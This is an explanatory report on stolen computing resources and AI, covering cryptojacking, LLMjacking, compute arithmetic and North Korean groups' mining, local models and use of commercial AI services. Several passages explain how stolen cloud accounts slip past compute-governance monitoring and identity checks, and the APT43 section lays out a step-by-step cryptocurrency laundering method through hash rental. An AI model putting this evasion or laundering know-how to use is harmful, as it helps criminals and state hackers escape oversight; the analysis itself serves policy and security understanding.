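# Stolen computing resources and the running of large AI models

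## Stolen computing and what large AI models need

States and criminal groups break into other people's servers, cloud accounts and AI subscriptions and run their own work there at the owner's expense. In a case that Google's security researchers described in November 2026, a thief used an organisation's API keys (secret strings that let a program use an online service, with the charges going to the key's owner) to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours. The organisation faced nearly a million dollars in charges, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

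Such thefts matter for more than the money lost, because several plans for keeping powerful AI from hostile actors assume that somebody can measure the use of computing and deny access to it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes one such plan. Cloud companies would verify who their customers are, record how much compute (computing power, counted in chips, chip-hours or operations) each one uses, tell large training runs from other work, and cut off customers who break the rules. The plan relies on the scale of the most advanced models, which developers train and run in data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips. Few customers work at that scale, so cloud companies would only need to monitor a few.

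When a thief uses a stolen cloud account, the cloud company still logs the chip-hours, but under the name of the victim, who may have passed an identity check long ago. If the thief uses a server that the victim owns, no cloud company logs the use. In both cases, no cloud company record connects the computing to the person using it. How much damage this does depends on how much computing a thief can get and how much a large model needs.

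### Ways of getting computing

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, considers the cost of premium models and fast chips one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Attackers can overcome this barrier in several ways, only some of which are theft.

| Route | Who pays | What the actor controls | Theft of computing? |
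| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owning chips | The actor | The machines and whatever fits on them | No |
| Smuggling chips past export controls | The actor, often through middlemen | The same | No, though it breaks export law |
| Renting openly | The actor | Machines or a model, for a period | No |
| Renting under a false name | Usually the actor | The same, until the provider notices | No, if the actor pays |
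| Hijacking machines | The owner | Whatever those machines can run | Yes |
| Stealing access to a hosted model | The account holder | Questions and answers, never the model itself | Yes |

Computing is stolen when somebody pays for it without having agreed to. Smuggling chips is not theft in this sense, because the smuggler has bought them. Accounts opened under false names are harder to classify. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba. At the peak they came from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Anthropic's complaint is about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another,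 usually stronger, one. If the accounts paid their bills, Anthropic sold computing to a customer it would have turned away, and nobody stole any unless the payment cards were stolen.

The distinction between false names and stolen keys matters because the defences differ. A better identity check can catch a false name, but it does little against someone who uses a real customer's key.

An intruder can hijack a victim's existing hardware or start new machines in the victim's cloud account. The technology site SiliconANGLE reports a case of the second kind from April 2026, in which an exposed access token let an attacker start high-performance GPU machines at the victim's expense. SecurityBrief US, describing what looks like the same intrusion, adds that the attacker requested a higher GPU quota. Such quotas affect any estimate of scale, because cloud companies limit access to their best chips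 and an intruder starts with the limit set for the victim's account.

Most of the thefts are either cryptojacking or LLMjacking. Cryptojacking is mining cryptocurrency on someone else's machines without permission. LLMjacking (from "large language model") is running AI models without permission, either on someone else's machines or through their paid access. The security company Sysdig, which coined "LLMjacking", defines it more narrowly as unauthorised use of models hosted in the cloud. Symantec, another security company, has since applied the term to models on people's own servers as well. Its researchers point out in Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) that running a model always costs someone money, either for processing time or in fees per token.

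### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces a model from data. The result is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions, and anyone who has the weights can do this on suitable hardware. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download them. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own machines or a cloud company's and sells access over the internet.

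Three rules of thumb give the size of each job. Work is measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) and text in tokens (pieces about as long as a short word). "Parameters" are the model's weights.

- Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters
- Memory for the weights, in bytes = parameters × bytes per parameter

The 2 is the number of operations the chip does per parameter for each token. It multiplies the parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. Training does the same forward pass, then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6.

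The word "active" matters because many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. The amount of computation depends only on these active parameters, so their number is also the right one to use in the training formula for such models. But all the parameters have to be held in memory. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore need little computation per token and still be too big for the machine's memory.

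Training a toy model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Generating a 1,000-token answer with it takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP, which is 60 million times less. The weights fill 2 gigabytes at two bytes each. The largest models are hundreds of times bigger or more, but training them still takes far more computation than using them once. This is the main reason a small stolen machine can be useful for AI at all.

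All three are approximations. The first two leave out the extra computation that very long texts require, and in practice chips run well below their rated speed. A model that reasons at length before answering also produces many more tokens than the user sees.

The amount of compute needed for a given ability also changes over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how better hardware provides more operations per dollar, while better algorithms get more performance from the same number of operations. AI chips doubled in operations per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and the compute needed for a fixed score in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these trends imply a roughly 160-fold fall in cost over four years. Actual costs fell by a similar factor. Training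 an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

There is less evidence for language models. Pilz and colleagues cite the company Mosaic, which claimed in 2022 to match OpenAI's GPT-3 for a tenth of its original cost of at least $4.6 million.

Half of this model does not apply to a thief. The victim pays, so the price of chips hardly matters, and the terms that count are f_a and b, the number of operations the thief can get before someone notices. Better algorithms help the thief as they help everyone, including the largest developers, which is why Pilz and colleagues expect those developers to stay ahead even while older abilities spread. They also warn that plenty of compute does not guarantee a powerful model, because large training runs are hard to engineer. Released weights let others skip the cost of training altogether, and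 nobody can take them back.

### Memory, links and kinds of chip

Counting chips, or even FLOP, can be badly misleading because a model's speed also depends on memory. To run a model at a useful speed, a chip needs the weights in fast memory close to it, and it must read all the active weights from that memory for each new token. For the toy model, that is 2 gigabytes per token. A good desktop machine's memory delivers about 100 gigabytes a second, which limits a single conversation to 50 tokens a second. A top AI GPU reads more than 3,000 gigabytes a second and could in principle exceed 1,500 tokens a second. With a model a hundred times larger, the desktop machine would need 2 seconds per token, assuming the weights fitted in its memory at all.

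When the weights do not fit on one chip, several chips can split them, but the chips must then pass intermediate results to each other for every token. Training needs more memory than running the model, around 16 bytes per parameter with common methods instead of two, because it must also store pending changes to the weights and a running record of past changes.

The chips in a training run also have to combine their changes to the model after each step. For the toy model, that means exchanging at least 2 gigabytes. Chips inside one AI server, with links that carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, do this in about a hundredth of a second. Over an ordinary one-gigabit network connection it takes 16 seconds, so a run of 20,000 steps would spend nearly four days on these exchanges. Some training methods exchange changes less often, but they have drawbacks. A thousand hijacked machines in different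 places are therefore much less suited to training than a thousand chips in one building.

The kind of chip matters as much:

- A CPU is the general processor in every computer. It can run any program, including a small AI model, but it does fairly few calculations at once.
- A GPU does many calculations in parallel. That suits AI, and it suits the mining of some cryptocurrencies. Cards that people bought for mining, though, often have little memory and slow links.
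- A mining ASIC computes one cryptocurrency's mining function and nothing else. No software can make it run a model.

Most cryptojackers get CPUs. The mining script that Symantec caught in a decoy server seems to have targeted camera servers, and it installed software for mining Monero, a currency that ordinary processors can mine. The number of machines in a headline such as Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* is almost no help in judging whether they could run a large AI model, because 3,400 small CPUs have many orders of magnitude less computing power than 3,400 AI servers.

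Bitcoin-mining ASICs are the clearest example of computing hardware that cannot run AI models. In November 2026 attackers redirected the mining power of more than a dozen client accounts at Luxor, a bitcoin-mining company, according to The Block's *Luxor hit by AI-enabled attack that redirected client hashrate, says vulnerability patched* (2026). The attackers could earn bitcoin that way, but they could not have run AI queries on those machines. Luxor's chief executive said the company had bought separate GPUs to run AI models for its own security work. Hash rental, which is paying for the output of someone else's mining machines for a period, has the same limit.

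### Who did it, and how sure anyone is

Security companies label intruders because they usually see the machines and methods used in an attack long before they can identify the people behind it. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", and analysts add a number once they are fairly confident that the activity comes from one organised group, generally one working for a state. UNC is short for "uncategorised". Google and its incident-response arm Mandiant use it for a cluster of activity that they have not yet matched to an established group. GTG numbers are Anthropic's labels for groups that it catches misusing its models. Microsoft uses weather names, with Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China and Sleet for North Korea. One group can have several names. For example, other companies use APT29 for the group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard.

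A hacker group with a UNC label may have a known sponsor. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes UNC2970 as backed by North Korea and UNC6148 as not yet attributed. The label is also applied to both spies and criminals.

The case of UNC6508 is a clear example of how uncertain attribution can be. Google suspects the group of running an open-weight model inside cloud environments it had broken into. This involves two separate guesses, that UNC6508 ran the model and that it works for China, which is usually worded as "China-linked". Neither guess proves that an official gave an order. The hedges are also quickly lost when the story is retold. The first line of Ticong (2026) says "suspected China-linked hackers", but the headline, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, drops both "suspected" and "linked".

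Anthropic attributed an espionage campaign against Ukrainian targets even more tentatively, saying the group's methods were "consistent with" Midnight Blizzard, CNA reports. The US government has tied Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Others can imitate a group's methods. Analysts also weigh shared servers, reused code, working hours and choice of victims, but intruders try to obscure these clues. UNC6508, for example, sent its traffic through machines in the United States. Most outsiders cannot check the attributions because the companies that publish them hold the evidence. Many of these companies sell security products or, like Anthropic with the Chinese laboratories, compete with the firms they accuse.

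There is usually much stronger evidence that a theft took place than of who committed it, because the victim has the logs and the invoice. Even when investigators correctly identify who broke in, they may not know who used the computing. Google's researchers found one group breaking into companies and another reselling the stolen access to subscribers for about $60 a month. In such an arrangement, the people sending requests to the model may never have accessed the victim's network themselves.

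## North Korea's mining on hijacked servers and rented machines

In the summer of 2017, a North Korean hacking group known as Andariel took over a South Korean company's server and used it to mine about $25,000 of the cryptocurrency Monero. Kwak Kyoung-ju, who led a hacking analysis team at the South Korean government-backed Financial Security Institute, made this claim to Bloomberg, and ITPro's *Is North Korea hacking computers to mine cryptocurrency?* repeated it. New sanctions had just banned many of North Korea's exports, and Kwak said Andariel was going after anything that brought in cash.

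To mine a cryptocurrency, a machine repeats a calculation with slightly different inputs until one result meets a target that the currency's network sets. The network then pays the miner in new coins. More computing power allows more attempts, and so earns more coins on average. Monero suits a thief because almost any server can mine it and its transaction record hides who paid whom. Kwak gave that secrecy as the reason for North Korea's apparent preference for Monero over Bitcoin.

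The UN Panel of Experts (2019), which monitored sanctions on North Korea for the Security Council, also included the $25,000 case, but its footnote cites the same Bloomberg article, so both accounts rest on one interview. Neither gives the server's hardware, how long it mined or the evidence for blaming Andariel. The date of the $25,000 valuation is also unclear. Cryptocurrency prices rose steeply during 2017 (Bitcoin went from $997 to $13,705 in about a year, according to ITPro), so coins mined in the summer could have been worth several times more by the winter.

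The Panel also described a Monero-mining program, analysed by the security company AlienVault, that would have sent its coins to servers at Kim Il Sung University in Pyongyang. The Panel named no victims and no earnings, and the program's design does not show that anybody ran it on a stolen machine. The Panel concluded from the $25,000 incident that North Korea's cryptojacking was becoming more sophisticated, but one incident can't show a trend. More plausibly, the Panel said that Monero's secrecy made the total income from such attacks hard to determine.

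### Mining inside North Korea

Other reports describe mining that may not have involved stolen computing. A UN member state told the Panel that a professional branch of the North Korean military was mining cryptocurrency. The Panel did not say whose machines were used, though it discussed cryptojacking separately. According to MIT Technology Review, the security company Recorded Future saw signs of Bitcoin mining in July 2017 and of Monero mining a year later, and later suggested that the operation was expanding.

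It is uncertain who was behind this mining. MIT Technology Review attributes it to the regime, while the Panel, citing an April 2018 Recorded Future report, mentions "elites and others with Internet access" inside the country. If the miners used machines in North Korea, they were using the country's own hardware and electricity, and the mining would be evidence of interest in cryptocurrency but very little evidence of an ability to steal computing resources.

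The Panel disbanded in April 2024 after a Russian veto, and eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that October to do similar work outside the UN, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) has headings on cryptocurrency heists, fake job interviews, ransomware, the sale of stolen data and the use of AI tools, but none on mining.

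The likely reason is that other crimes pay much better. The team attributes at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency thefts between January 2024 and September 2025 to North Korea, more than 100,000 times the reported yield of Andariel's server. An investigator with limited time would study the thefts first. The missing heading is therefore fairly good evidence that mining was not an important source of money, but only weak evidence that it had stopped.

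### How APT43 used rented mining power

A different group, APT43, appears to have used mining to launder coins it had already stolen. The group mainly spies on governments, academics and think tanks, especially in South Korea and the United States. *APT43*, a March 2023 report by the security company Mandiant, concludes with high confidence that the group works for the North Korean state and with moderate confidence that it belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main foreign intelligence service.

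The laundering method relies on hash rental and on cloud mining, a similar service. The Block's *North Korean group used crypto to launder stolen funds* (2023) explains that a cloud-mining customer pays a fee instead of installing and running machines, which stay at a shared site somewhere else. As Mandiant describes it, the laundering would go like this:

1. APT43 steals cryptocurrency. For a currency such as Bitcoin, a public record called the blockchain lists every transfer, so investigators can follow the stolen coins from wallet to wallet.
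2. The group pays a hash-rental or cloud-mining company with the stolen coins.
3. The company's machines mine for the group, and the proceeds go to a wallet that the group has chosen.
4. Clean coins arrive in that wallet. The blockchain contains no transfer connecting them to the theft or to the rental payment.
5. The group spends the clean coins on what it needs for spying.

The blockchain doesn't show the connection between the stolen coins and the newly mined ones, but the rental company's records may, because the company received the payment and knows which wallet its customer chose. An investigator who can obtain those records, and who already knows that the payment was made with stolen coins, can link the two. This laundering method works best with a company that asks few questions, keeps few records or operates where investigators can't demand them.

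Customers who rent mining power should also expect to get back less than they paid, because the company renting it out has to cover its electricity and machines and make a profit. An ordinary customer is betting that prices will rise, but a launderer can accept a loss as the price of clean coins, much as other launderers pay a fee to a mixer, a service that pools many people's coins to hide where each came from. According to CyberScoop's *North Korean hackers turn to ‘cloud mining’ for crypto*, which cites Mandiant's report, APT43 seemed to be using cloud mining to avoid mixers, which police had begun to watch more closely.

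APT43 bought this computing with stolen money and hijacked none of it. The rental company agreed to the sale, was paid, and provided the service it had promised. The victims were the owners of the stolen coins, so this case does not belong in a count of North Korea's stolen computing.

In its full report, Mandiant also called the group's use of hash rental "likely". Plan, Ta and colleagues (2023) left that word out of *APT43*, a blog post announcing the report, and wrote that the group buys these services. The report's cautious wording is safer to rely on. Mandiant gave no amounts and named no rental company when describing the method in the report, so outsiders cannot check how much mining power the group rented or for how long.

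The amounts were probably small. Mandiant thinks APT43 steals to fund its own spying, which requires domain names and servers, unlike groups whose main job is to raise money for the regime. "They don't need $100 million to rent servers," Joe Dobson, a Mandiant analyst, told CyberScoop. Mandiant found the group paying for infrastructure and hardware with PayPal, American Express cards and Bitcoin that probably came from earlier operations.

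APT43 has also used other people's machines without paying. In 2018 it delivered malware through websites it had broken into. This is a common use of hijacked servers, and it takes so little computing that almost any machine will do, however slow. Spies want these machines because the addresses look innocent and the records lead investigators to someone else.

### The cloud intrusion of 2025

The most capable North Korean intrusion in this part of the record ended in the theft of cryptocurrency. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes a 2025 break-in at a cryptocurrency company. Google attributes it with moderate confidence to a group it calls UNC4899 and considers state-sponsored.

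The hackers tricked one of the company's developers into running a malicious file on a work computer. From there they reached the company's cloud environment, probably through the developer's logged-in sessions. They gained broad control of Kubernetes, a system that starts, stops and connects programs across many machines. They then found a database password, took over several valuable customer accounts and withdrew several million dollars in cryptocurrency.

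UNC4899's high-privilege control of Kubernetes matters for stolen computing because it let the group decide what the company's machines ran. The group used this control to install a backdoor, a hidden program for getting back in, and could presumably have installed a mining program or an AI model in much the same way. Google describes no such use. Why would a group with that much access take the coins and not use the machines for computing?

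The group probably stole coins rather than computing mostly because the coins were already there, and computing would have been harder to turn into as much money. Suppose it took $3 million, and a good AI GPU rents for about $3 an hour. Computing of the same value would be a million GPU-hours, or a thousand GPUs running for six weeks. A cryptocurrency exchange has no obvious reason to own that many AI GPUs, so the thieves would have had to start them in the company's account, get past its quotas and keep the charges unnoticed for six weeks. They would also have needed buyers, who would be unlikely to pay full price for access that could end at any moment. Mining would have been no easier, since earning $3 million would have taken 120 servers, each earning as much as Andariel's.

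Coins are also more flexible than six weeks of hijacked GPUs, which are useful only for computing, and only until the owner notices. Someone with $3 million in coins can spend it on computing later, perhaps under a false name, or on missile parts.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team identifies UNC4899 as TraderTraitor, one of two groups that grew out of a team the Reconnaissance General Bureau formed in 2016 or 2017 to steal cryptocurrency. Its members target holders of cryptocurrency, and their superiors presumably judge them by how much they steal, so their lack of interest in computing resources is little evidence of what a group with orders to find GPUs would do. But the break-in shows that at least one North Korean group can get deep enough into a company's cloud to run its own programs there.

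Even if intruders did use the computing, the published figures might not show it. In the same report, Google sorts the cloud intrusions that Mandiant worked on in the second half of 2025 by what the intruders wanted. Data theft accounts for 73% and fraud or financial theft for 15%. Another 5% involve intruders taking over cloud resources, but the examples are hosting fake login pages and sending fraudulent text messages, not mining or AI. Yet elsewhere Google Cloud reports several cases of intruders installing miners within about 48 hours of the announcement of a software flaw. Mandiant's figures come from its own incident-response and monitoring work, and a company that finds a miner on a server will often just delete it, so the figures probably undercount quiet use of computing, whoever is behind it.

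### What mining hardware is worth for AI

Even a country with a great deal of mining power, stolen or not, would have less computing power for AI than that term suggests. The table compares typical hardware, using rounded rated speeds. The last column gives the time needed to train the toy model from the first section, which has one billion parameters and takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train, if the hardware ran at full speed throughout. Real training would take at least two or three times as long.

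| Hardware | FLOP per second | Memory | Memory speed | Time to train the toy model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bitcoin-mining ASIC | None usable | None usable | None usable | Impossible |
| Two-processor server from about 2017 | 2 × 10^12 | 128 GB | 100 GB a second | About 2 years |
| Mining rig with eight gaming cards | 1.6 × 10^14 | 64 GB (8 per card) | 450 GB a second per card | About 9 days |
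| AI server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs | 8 × 10^15 | 640 GB (80 per GPU) | Over 3,000 GB a second per GPU | About 4 hours |

No software can make a mining ASIC run an AI model, so these chips are useless for AI in any number. Any Bitcoin-mining power that APT43 rented is also useless for AI.

Monero mining is different because it mostly uses ordinary processors (CPUs). In 2017 people mined Monero on both CPUs and GPUs, but in 2019 its developers switched to a mining function that favours CPUs. A hijacked Monero miner is therefore usually a normal server, which can run a small AI model. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 gigabytes. A server that reads 100 gigabytes a second from memory could run it at about 12 tokens a second, which is somewhat faster than most people read and fast enough for drafting phishing emails.

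Training depends heavily on arithmetic, and it takes 500 of the servers in the table to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. The gap is much smaller for a single conversation with a model, perhaps 30 to one, because memory speed matters more there than arithmetic. A collection of hijacked servers could therefore run many separate conversations with small models, but it would be a poor substitute for even one AI server for training.

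GPU rigs, which people once built in large numbers to mine Ethereum, come closest to AI hardware. Their first weakness is memory. Eight cards with 8 gigabytes each can hold a model of about 50 gigabytes with some room to spare. If each card holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next, the rig can produce about nine tokens a second. The cards exchange very little data this way, so slow links hardly matter. But a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, so it would need at least eight such rigs linked over a network.

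Training makes both weaknesses worse. At 16 bytes per parameter, the whole rig has room for at most four billion parameters, and even the toy model does not fit on one card. Training also requires the cards to exchange data, but miners usually attached each card through a link that carries around a gigabyte a second or less, because mining needs almost no communication between cards. Exchanging the toy model's 2 gigabytes of changes would take at least 2 seconds per step, against about a hundredth of a second inside an AI server. An owner could still train small models this way, but nobody would choose this setup for a large one.

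The most valuable thing at a large mining site is often the electricity supply. A site with 10 megawatts can run nearly 3,000 Bitcoin machines (ASICs) at 3.5 kilowatts each. After allowing for cooling, the same supply could run roughly 800 AI servers, or 6,400 GPUs. Converting the site would mean removing the old machines, putting in better cooling and fast networks, and buying the servers, which alone would cost $240 million at $300,000 each. An owner with money and several months can do this. An intruder who has taken over the site's computers can control the ASICs and redirect the coins, but can't install GPUs.

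### How much stolen computing the record supports

Taken at face value, the record contains one hijacked server with a known yield, one mining program with no known victims, some mining that may have used North Korea's own machines, one likely purchase of mining power, and one cloud intrusion in which the thieves wanted cryptocurrency. This evidence supports the claim that North Korean groups have mined on at least one stolen machine and can break into systems where they could use much more computing power, but it is too thin to support the claim that North Korea commands large amounts of stolen computing.

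Most of this activity would be hard to see, so a rough upper estimate is useful. Suppose that cryptojacking had secretly earned North Korea 1% as much as its cryptocurrency thefts did in 2024. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team puts those thefts at about $1.19 billion, so mining would have brought in about $12 million. At $25,000 per server, that would take nearly 500 hijacked servers. If they were like the server in the table, together they could do about as much arithmetic as one H100.

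This estimate depends on guesses about Andariel's server, and the yield per machine changes with Monero's price and the number of people mining it. The "server" may have been a cluster of 20 machines, in which case the total would be about 20 H100s. Twenty actual H100s could run a good open-weight model for a team of hackers, but the same computing power spread over 10,000 ordinary servers in different companies would be much less useful. Even the 20-H100 figure would have to be thousands of times too low for the mining income to imply computing on the scale of a large AI developer.

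North Korean groups' later activity also suggests that they would rather pay for computing than steal it. The monitoring team describes Andariel, which once mined on someone else's server, as mainly a spying group. It says Andariel uses ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to cover its running costs, including "procuring virtual infrastructure". APT43 similarly buys computing with stolen cryptocurrency. Rented machines are more dependable than hijacked ones, and customers can choose the hardware.

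This analysis is weak mainly because it extrapolates from ordinary servers. Mining income is weak evidence about thefts of AI hardware, and a few successful thefts could yield more computing power than everything counted above. A single hijacked AI server with eight H100s can do as much arithmetic per second as 4,000 servers like the one in the table.

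## Where North Korea's computing for AI comes from

North Koreans who want to use AI could run it on their own machines, use commercial services, rent cloud machines or hijack other people's machines. There is good public evidence that they use commercial services, fair evidence that they run small models on machines they control, and very little evidence that they rent or hijack AI hardware. In theory, though, the cryptocurrency thefts of 2025 and 2026 brought in enough money to rent a huge number of AI chips.

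### Kimsuky's local models

The most detailed account of North Korean hackers running models themselves comes from Genians, a South Korean security software company. In August 2026 it reported on Kimsuky, a spying group under the Reconnaissance General Bureau that largely overlaps with the group Mandiant calls APT43. Genians' researchers spent months going through logs from the servers that Kimsuky used to control malware on victims' computers. They found that the hackers were using the same infrastructure to test malware, manage stolen data and try out AI.

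The logs contained traces of three programs for running open-weight models on a user's own computer: Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. Genians found the pair of key files that Ollama generates the first time it starts, which shows that somebody had run the program and not only downloaded it. Genians also found a database that GPT4All creates when a user connects documents to a model. The program then searches the documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This would help spies who steal more documents than they can read, and Genians suggests that the group could use it that way. The database doesn't show which documents the hackers connected or how good the answers were.

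Kimsuky had also collected speech-recognition software, libraries for building AI into its own programs, and Korean-language tutorials, some for beginners. Genians found no large training datasets or fine-tuned models, and concluded that the hackers were learning to use existing AI rather than building their own.

All of this could have happened on one desktop computer, since Ollama and GPT4All can run small models on ordinary PCs. Genians does not describe the machines' processors or memory. Some of the libraries speed up models on Nvidia GPUs, but anyone can download them without having a GPU.

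It is also unclear whose machines these were. Genians refers to the group's "own infrastructure", but hackers often rent or hijack the servers they use to control malware. Genians does not explain how Kimsuky got these. At least one control server had a South Korean address. The logs listed "Arirang", a brand of North Korean tablets and phones, as the manufacturer of one computer. That could mean the computer came from North Korea, though Genians considers the clue too weak to settle the matter.

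The Next Web's *North Korea’s hackers are building their own AI tools* cautions that nobody could independently verify Genians' findings. Genians also has a commercial interest, since its report ends by recommending its own detection product. Still, the report's details are specific and consistent, and its claim that a spying group tried out free software is modest. The report is fairly good evidence that Kimsuky ran small models locally, but poor evidence of how much computing the group has.

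The Next Web says the hackers use local models to stay out of sight of AI companies. This is a plausible reason for using them on stolen documents, but it can't be the only reason they use local models, because the same logs show them using ChatGPT.

### Old graphics cards in research institutes

North Korean universities and institutes also do AI research, and their published papers sometimes name the hardware they used. The Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean government think tank, has used such papers to work out which American chips North Korea has. In November 2025 it reported that North Korean researchers were using restricted Nvidia GPUs. Patrick, in *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto*, identifies the model as the GeForce RTX 2700. Nvidia has never sold a card with that name, so this is probably an error for RTX 2070.

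The RTX 2070 appears in a follow-up that INSS published in June 2026, covering papers from 2023 to 2026. The Taiwanese journalist 羅 (2026), in *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡*, lists three chips from it, all of which went on sale between 2016 and 2018:

- The GeForce RTX 2070 is a consumer card for playing video games.
- The Tesla P100 is a card for servers and supercomputers.
- The Snapdragon 820, made by Qualcomm, is a phone processor.

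Calling these chips "banned" is therefore misleading, because US rules restrict almost any computer hardware going to North Korea, whether or not it is powerful. An RTX 2070 has 8 gigabytes of memory and reads about 450 gigabytes a second. It could hold a model with eight billion parameters at half a byte each and produce at most about 110 tokens a second, which is plenty for one person. These chips are much less suited to training. A P100 does roughly 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second, about a fiftieth of an H100's rate. Training the toy model from the first section would take one P100 ten weeks at full speed, and the 16 gigabytes of data structures needed for training would fill the card's memory.

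Such hardware is good enough for the tasks in the papers. The researchers worked on face recognition, speech synthesis, accent identification and tracking people in video, which need far smaller models than a chatbot does. MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025) summarises the INSS finding as a long effort to develop lightweight methods for places with little power and little data.

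Papers are decent evidence that their authors had access to a chip, since they have little reason to lie about using an eight-year-old graphics card. They are much worse evidence of how many chips there are, because an author reports the card used in an experiment and not the institution's other hardware. The card might also have been outside North Korea, since a foreign partner could have run some experiments. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), published on 38 North, the Stimson Center's website about the country, describes an AI researcher at Kim Il Sung University who co-authored studies with Chinese scientists between 2018 and 2020. Papers can also understate the quality of North Korea's chips, because a military unit with better ones would be unlikely to reveal them in an international journal.

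According to 羅, Kim Min Jung, who wrote the INSS report, concluded that the papers do not show that North Korea has built large AI infrastructure, but they do show civilian graphics cards and servers fit for a research institute. She suspects that the chips came second-hand or through third countries, in a supply network centred on China, which would be smuggling rather than theft of computing. INSS also warned that better AI hardware could speed up cryptocurrency theft, but Patrick's headline presents this as already happening.

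Other specialists describe a similar shortage. Choi Hyun-kyu, a researcher at a South Korean science-information institute, said that North Korea imports open-source models and adapts them heavily but has not reached the kind of model that needs huge capital, according to 머니투데이's *세계대회 휩쓸었던 PC바둑 개발자도 있다...북한 AI 기술에 '깜짝'* (2026). *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (윤, 2025) adds that the country is short of energy and hardware, and that its closed network leaves it short of data. North Korean state media give a more positive account. A Pyongyang Times article, described in *北, 올해 '최우수 정보기술' 10개 선정...인공지능(AI) 두각* (이, 2026), credits a Kim Il Sung University institute with building its own cloud computing system. Even if this is true, it doesn't show how many machines the institute has, because such a system is mainly software for sharing machines and could run on ten or ten thousand of them.

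### Commercial AI services

The evidence is strongest for North Koreans using AI models that run on outside companies' computers. Providers can see the requests, and several security researchers have reached the same conclusion from different evidence.

Genians' logs show that one of the hackers wrote a question in Korean about Microsoft's antivirus software, translated it into English with Google Translate, and pasted the result into a ChatGPT window. Genians repeated the translation and got identical English text. Other Korean text in the logs follows North Korean spelling rules. The group had also installed Cursor, a programming tool that sends code to AI models, and used it to edit files.

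Google has named UNC2970, a group it considers backed by North Korea, among the hackers using its Gemini models. Kim's *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence* recounts Anthropic's August 2025 disclosure that North Korean IT workers abroad were using commercial AI to write code, disguise their identities and complete assignments for their employers. Both companies were describing use of their own services, so they had better evidence than an outsider who sees only a suspiciously fluent email. Readers still have to take the companies' word that the users were North Korean.

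Some claims of AI use are inferred only from the output. The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* (2025) reports that Kimsuky sent emails with a forged South Korean military ID card in July 2025, and that Genians presumed a generative AI service had made the image. Microsoft found that Onyx Sleet, its name for Andariel, made more than 100 personalised PDFs as bait in August and September 2026. Dozens appeared within minutes of each other, so Microsoft thought it very likely that an AI platform had written them. VOA's *북한 해킹조직, SI 활용 일상화…사이버 공격 고도화 우려* reports these Microsoft findings and adds that the company believes another group, Jade Sleet, routinely uses AI for tasks ranging from researching targets to debugging malware. US and Japanese investigators treat Jade Sleet as the same group as TraderTraitor.

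These activities take very little computing. Suppose that each of Onyx Sleet's 100 documents required 3,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters. That is 300,000 tokens at 2 × 10^11 FLOP each, or 6 × 10^16 FLOP in total. One H100 could do this in a minute at its rated speed, or perhaps several minutes in practice. A group that needs only a few GPU-minutes has no reason to build or take over a data centre.

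OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not sell to North Korea, so its hackers must disguise their location or identity. Genians found a VPN, which hides a user's location, running alongside Cursor. But using a false name on a free or paid account is not theft of computing. It would not be surprising if the hackers also used stolen accounts, since they routinely steal passwords, but none of these findings establishes that they did.

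### Rented cloud machines

A North Korean group could also rent GPUs and run a model of its choice on them, as 38 North warned in January 2024. Cloud companies offered access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips over the internet, while sanctions and export controls mostly concerned physical goods. A North Korean researcher could take a model that foreigners had already trained and adapt it with a small amount of new data, which needs much less computing than training from scratch. 38 North recommended that governments talk to cloud companies about screening new customers.

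The closest recent thing to an observed case of North Koreans renting GPUs is FaceStealer, a campaign in which North Korean hackers used deepfake videos and fake online meetings to steal more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. The FBI seized cloud-based infrastructure that the hackers had used, according to The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026). The hackers may not have made the deepfakes on those cloud machines. They may only have used them to store the more than 900 webcam recordings of victims that the FBI also seized, which wouldn't require GPUs. The Korea Times also does not say whether the hackers rented the machines or broke into them.

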